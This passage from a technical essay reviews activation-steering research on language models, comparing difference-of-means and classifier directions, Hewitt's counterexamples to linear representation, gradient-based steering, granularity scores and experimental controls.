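Beaglehole and colleagues raise a puzzle about their own method that remains unsolved. A direction that distinguishes two groups of activations often also turns one group into the other, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. That success suggests but does not establish that the direction is how the model represents the concept.

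### Two ellipses

As a numerical example of their two elongated clouds, suppose that activations without the concept are centred at $(0,0)$ and activations with it at $(2,8)$. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The line between the centres runs along $(1,4)$. The best linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, as in the earlier examples, so its direction is $(4,1)$, which is 62° away.

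If we start at the centre of the group without the concept and move along $(4,1)$, the classifier's score, $4x_1+x_2$, reaches 16 at about $(3.8,\,0.9)$. The score at the other centre is also 16, so the classifier can't distinguish this point from a typical activation with the concept. But when distance is measured in standard deviations, only about 4% of those activations are at least this far from their centre.

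Part of the answer to the puzzle is that the classifier's direction always points at least partly the right way. If $\delta$ is the difference between the centres and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group, the classifier's direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta > 0 .$$

In this example, each unit moved along the classifier's direction also covers 0.47 units along the line towards the other centre. In thousands of dimensions, that share could be close to zero, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation.

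The rest depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Let $F(h)$ measure how strongly the output shows the concept when the activation is $h$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $F$. For a small coefficient,

$$F(h+\varepsilon v)\approx F(h)+\varepsilon\, g^\top v .$$

If the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, the difference of means has four times the effect of the classifier's direction. If they respond only to the first, the reverse is true. The labelled activations determine the two ellipses but not $g$.

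The two directions coincide in the special case where the centres differ only along one of the ellipses' axes, because dividing by the variance then changes the vector's length but not its direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves a version of this for groups that are symmetric about their other axes. The shared direction is then also the shortest way across the boundary between the groups.

### The best detector is usually not the best steering vector

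Real concepts don't seem to come very close to this special case. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares detection and steering along a whole family of directions,

$$v_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the classifier's, and a very large one gives the difference of means. The researchers tried 13 values of $\lambda$, as well as the difference of means, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B for truthfulness and positive sentiment.

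In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

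The result for sentiment was less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% larger effect. But when the researchers found the direction from texts like the ones they steered, this gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. In 59 of 60 combinations across other layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best detector was.

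With centred data, every $v_\lambda$ is the direction of a ridge regression probe with some penalty. Researchers who choose the penalty by how well the probe predicts held-out labels will tend to choose one too small for steering. This could explain much of linear regression's poor performance on the 512-concept benchmark. An RFM tuned on held-out labels may have the same problem, but the study didn't test one.

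Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by the covariance of the activations recovers the difference of means, a correction that Haufe and colleagues derived for brain-imaging data in 2014. In the example above, multiplying $(4,1)$ by the variances gives $(4,16)$, which points along $(1,4)$. One could apply the same multiplication to an RFM's top eigenvector and test whether the result steers better. If it does, the original eigenvector was mainly a good detector.

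### Three arguments for representation

There is a reasonable case for treating concept directions as representations. First, a single vector can both detect a concept and steer towards it, so it appears to meet both of Lee and colleagues' conditions, that the concept is linearly formed and that the model uses it. Second, the effect grows with the coefficient, as when the ratings in steered product reviews rose steadily from negative to positive. Third, directions can be added, as in the rhyming lies about the missing cookie. Chris Olah of Anthropic called the last two properties "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in July 2024.

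Scaling and addition are weaker evidence than they look. Any smooth function is nearly linear over small enough steps. With two steering vectors,

$$F(h+a v_1+b v_2)\approx F(h)+a\,g^\top v_1+b\,g^\top v_2+\tfrac12\big(a^2\,v_1^\top Q v_1+2ab\,v_1^\top Q v_2+b^2\,v_2^\top Q v_2\big),$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives. When $a$ and $b$ are small, the terms with $Q$ hardly matter, and the effects scale and add for any two vectors at all. Linear behaviour is informative only when steering is strong enough for those terms to matter and they turn out to be small. In the program-translation experiment, steering certainly changed the output, but the coefficients for Llama covered only a factor of two.

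Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour when researchers can observe only one layer. This could happen if the later layers don't respond to some vector $u$, because $v$ and $v+u$ then have the same effect, however long $u$ is. In the ellipse example, if only the second coordinate affects behaviour, $(0,1)$ and $(3,1)$ steer equally well.

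### One vector, four tasks

Two experiments from November 2026 are a more direct challenge. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. One of the four tasks was to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a judge model decided whether the response was negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in related work but switched because ordinary responses are already rather positive.

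In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single vector $v$ and four coefficients $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steered the model towards the first task alone, adding $\alpha_2 v$ steered it towards the second alone, and likewise for the other two. This contradicts the idea that scaling a vector only changes the intensity of a concept, because a larger coefficient produced a different behaviour.

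In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If behaviours composed by addition, the sum should have produced both of the original ones.

A very small network can do the same thing. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of two steering vectors, and that three units in a later layer each produce one behaviour:

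| Amounts $(x_1,x_2)$ | $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ | $\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$ | $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector alone produces its own behaviour, and the two together produce only the third. Scaling a single vector can also produce different behaviours. The function $\max(0,\alpha)-2\max(0,\alpha-1)+\max(0,\alpha-2)$ rises to 1 at $\alpha=1$ and is zero again from $\alpha=2$ onwards. Four copies of it, shifted along the $\alpha$ axis, would give four behaviours at four strengths. Language models contain many nonlinear units, and gradient descent can adjust thousands of a vector's coordinates to exploit them.

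Another, more mundane reason to doubt that the coefficient measures intensity is that adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* discusses. If an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it, coefficients of 5, 10 and 20 turn the activation by 27°, 45° and 63° and stretch it to 11.2, 14.1 and 22.4. Normalization in transformer layers removes much of the change in length, so doubling the coefficient can have much less than double the effect. This could explain why an effect levels off, but not why one task would replace another.

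Hewitt's vectors show that a vector can steer towards a concept at some strength without representing it. Otherwise, the first vector would represent four unrelated tasks. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have this strange property, so they are much weaker evidence about vectors derived from labelled activations.

Hewitt anticipates that objection and sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature more natural than a vector trained by gradient descent. Averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and the trained vectors steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

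One possible definition requires the method to find the direction without using the steered output. Differences of means, linear probes and RFMs all satisfy this, except when choosing the coefficient, but Hewitt's training doesn't. Methods that satisfy the definition can't search for a vector with four separate effects, so they could only find one by accident, which seems unlikely. However, a direction found this way could still behave nonlinearly at high strength.

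The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear directions, also survives, as Hewitt accepts. Hewitt recommends no longer relying on linearity as a general rule and putting more effort into evaluation. This is good advice for anyone choosing between steering methods, because they can test whether a vector produces the right output without a theory of why it does.

### Gradients of the language model

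If the aim is to change the output, it makes sense to look for $g$ directly. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared this approach with activation differences on 15 tasks and ten language models. The tasks covered gender, emotion, the language of a text and several abstract patterns such as repetition.

Their method starts from two possible continuations of the same text, for instance "she" and "he". They compute three kinds of difference between the two:

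- *Activation values.* They fill in each word, record the activation and subtract one from the other.
- *Activation gradients.* They stop before the word and compute how the model's loss for each continuation would change with the activation.
- *Parameter gradients.* They compute how the loss would change with the model's weights. Steering then means changing the weights.

The simplest version of each method averages these differences over many texts. Activation values were best for detection and gradients for steering. Parameter gradients had the largest steering effect, but activation gradients achieved most of the improvement without changing any weights. Replacing the average with a small trained encoder and decoder made detection worse and didn't consistently help steering.

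With the usual loss, the activation gradient for one text is, up to its sign,

$$g(x)=\nabla_h\big[\log p(\text{she}\mid x)-\log p(\text{he}\mid x)\big].$$

This is the gradient of the language model's own output, so it gives the direct effect of a small step on the choice between the two words. The AGOP in an RFM instead uses the gradient of the separate kernel predictor, which does not depend on the language model's later layers. In the ellipse example, the predictor's gradient points along $(4,1)$, while the language model's gradient points along $(0,1)$ if its later layers respond only to the second coordinate.

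Drechsel and Herbold also average the gradients themselves, so opposite gradients cancel, which they don't in the AGOP.

The AGOP originally used the gradients of the network under study. One could do the same here by averaging the outer products of $g(x)$ over prompts and taking the top eigenvector. This would require differentiating the language model for every prompt, which takes modest compute for a few hundred prompts. Comparing that eigenvector with the RFM's would show how much the choice of gradient matters when everything else is the same.

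The advantage of gradients in this study may not carry over fully to personas and styles. The tasks involve a choice between specific continuations, which the gradient methods use to find their directions, but a concept like fear of marriage has no such pair of words. The activation values also come from after the word, while steering has to act before it, so they may capture "the last word was 'she'" more than "the next word will be 'she'". Most RFM experiments avoid this problem by taking the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

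### Directions that vary between questions

A single vector is a representation of a concept only if the concept shifts activations in roughly the same direction each time. Robertson and colleagues' granularity score, which was higher for concepts that were harder to steer, measures this. At each layer, Robertson and colleagues computed activation differences for 5 pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Let $\mathcal A$ be the average cosine between all these differences and $\gamma$ the average cosine between differences for the same question. Granularity is

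$$\mathcal G=\frac{\gamma}{\mathcal A}.$$

Suppose a concept moves activations along $(1,0)$ for half the questions and along $(0,1)$ for the other half. Differences for the same question all point the same way, so $\gamma=1$. The average cosine over all pairs is about 0.5, so the granularity is 2. The average direction, $(1,1)$, has a cosine of 0.71 with each actual shift. In general, if the differences all have the same length, their average cosine with the mean direction is about $\sqrt{\mathcal A}$, and no other single vector has a higher average cosine with them.

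Dividing by $\mathcal A$ separates real variation from noise. If two wordings of an instruction give different directions even for the same question, $\gamma$ is also low, and better estimation may help. If the directions agree within each question but change from one question to the next, better estimation won't produce a single vector that works for every question.

Researchers can use the structure in some of the variation. For "hallucinating", the differences formed two clear groups, and the average across both steered poorly, but clustering them first gave a usable direction. However, such remedies mostly helped concepts whose granularity was already low, and the others stayed close to the limit predicted from their granularity.

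A different explanation attributes the variation to how the model responds to a vector. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) observes that the same vector works on one input and fails on another. Gao describes a central axis and a plane at right angles to it, with some sectors of the plane sensitive to steering and others not. On this account, two activations could lie equally far along the concept direction and still respond differently to the same vector. Granularity wouldn't detect this difference, because it compares the shifts that prompts produce without steering the model.

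### Controls that could separate the explanations

Steering in any direction can change a model's behaviour, especially when the model is undecided. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this on factual questions by steering three models towards saying that they didn't know. On questions where the models gave unstable wrong answers, the concept direction raised the share of such admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1, so most of this effect was specific to the concept direction. Steering with the concept direction also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of a different group of wrong answers, but the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections are weak evidence that steering recovered knowledge.

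A random vector is an easy control for an RFM to beat, because the RFM's direction always lies in the space that the training activations span, and most random vectors lie almost entirely outside it. Shuffling the labels and refitting the RFM would give a fairer control, since the activations and algorithm stay the same but the labels no longer track the concept. The choice of control matters even more when the steering strength depends on the context, because trained strengths can make random directions steer the model too.

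*Side effects.* Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The same study therefore compared directions at a fixed value of

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

the average change in the model's next-token predictions on a set $N$ of neutral sentences. Without this, a vector could seem better because it pushes harder on everything. Predictions on neutral text don't cover every kind of damage, and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks with the steering on.

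Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with the same vectors at the same strength while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed tasks that involved taking risks. Across nine methods of finding the vectors, the directions that controlled what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. The 512-concept benchmark tests a fear or a preference by asking the model questions, so a high score may show little more than control over how the model describes itself.

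A steering vector may not transfer even between two writing tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested vectors for writing preferences on summaries and emails, and found that their effectiveness varied. A vector that works only on the kind of task it came from may represent that task's usual wording.

If a direction represents one concept, that concept should grow steadily stronger as the coefficient increases over a wide range, until the text breaks down, and no other concept should take its place. Hewitt's first vector would fail this test only if the judge also looked for the other three tasks. Hsu and colleagues tried 20 fixed strengths for each direction, a range wide enough to be informative, but they scored each output only for the intended behaviour. They would therefore have counted a second behaviour at another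 strength as an ordinary failure.
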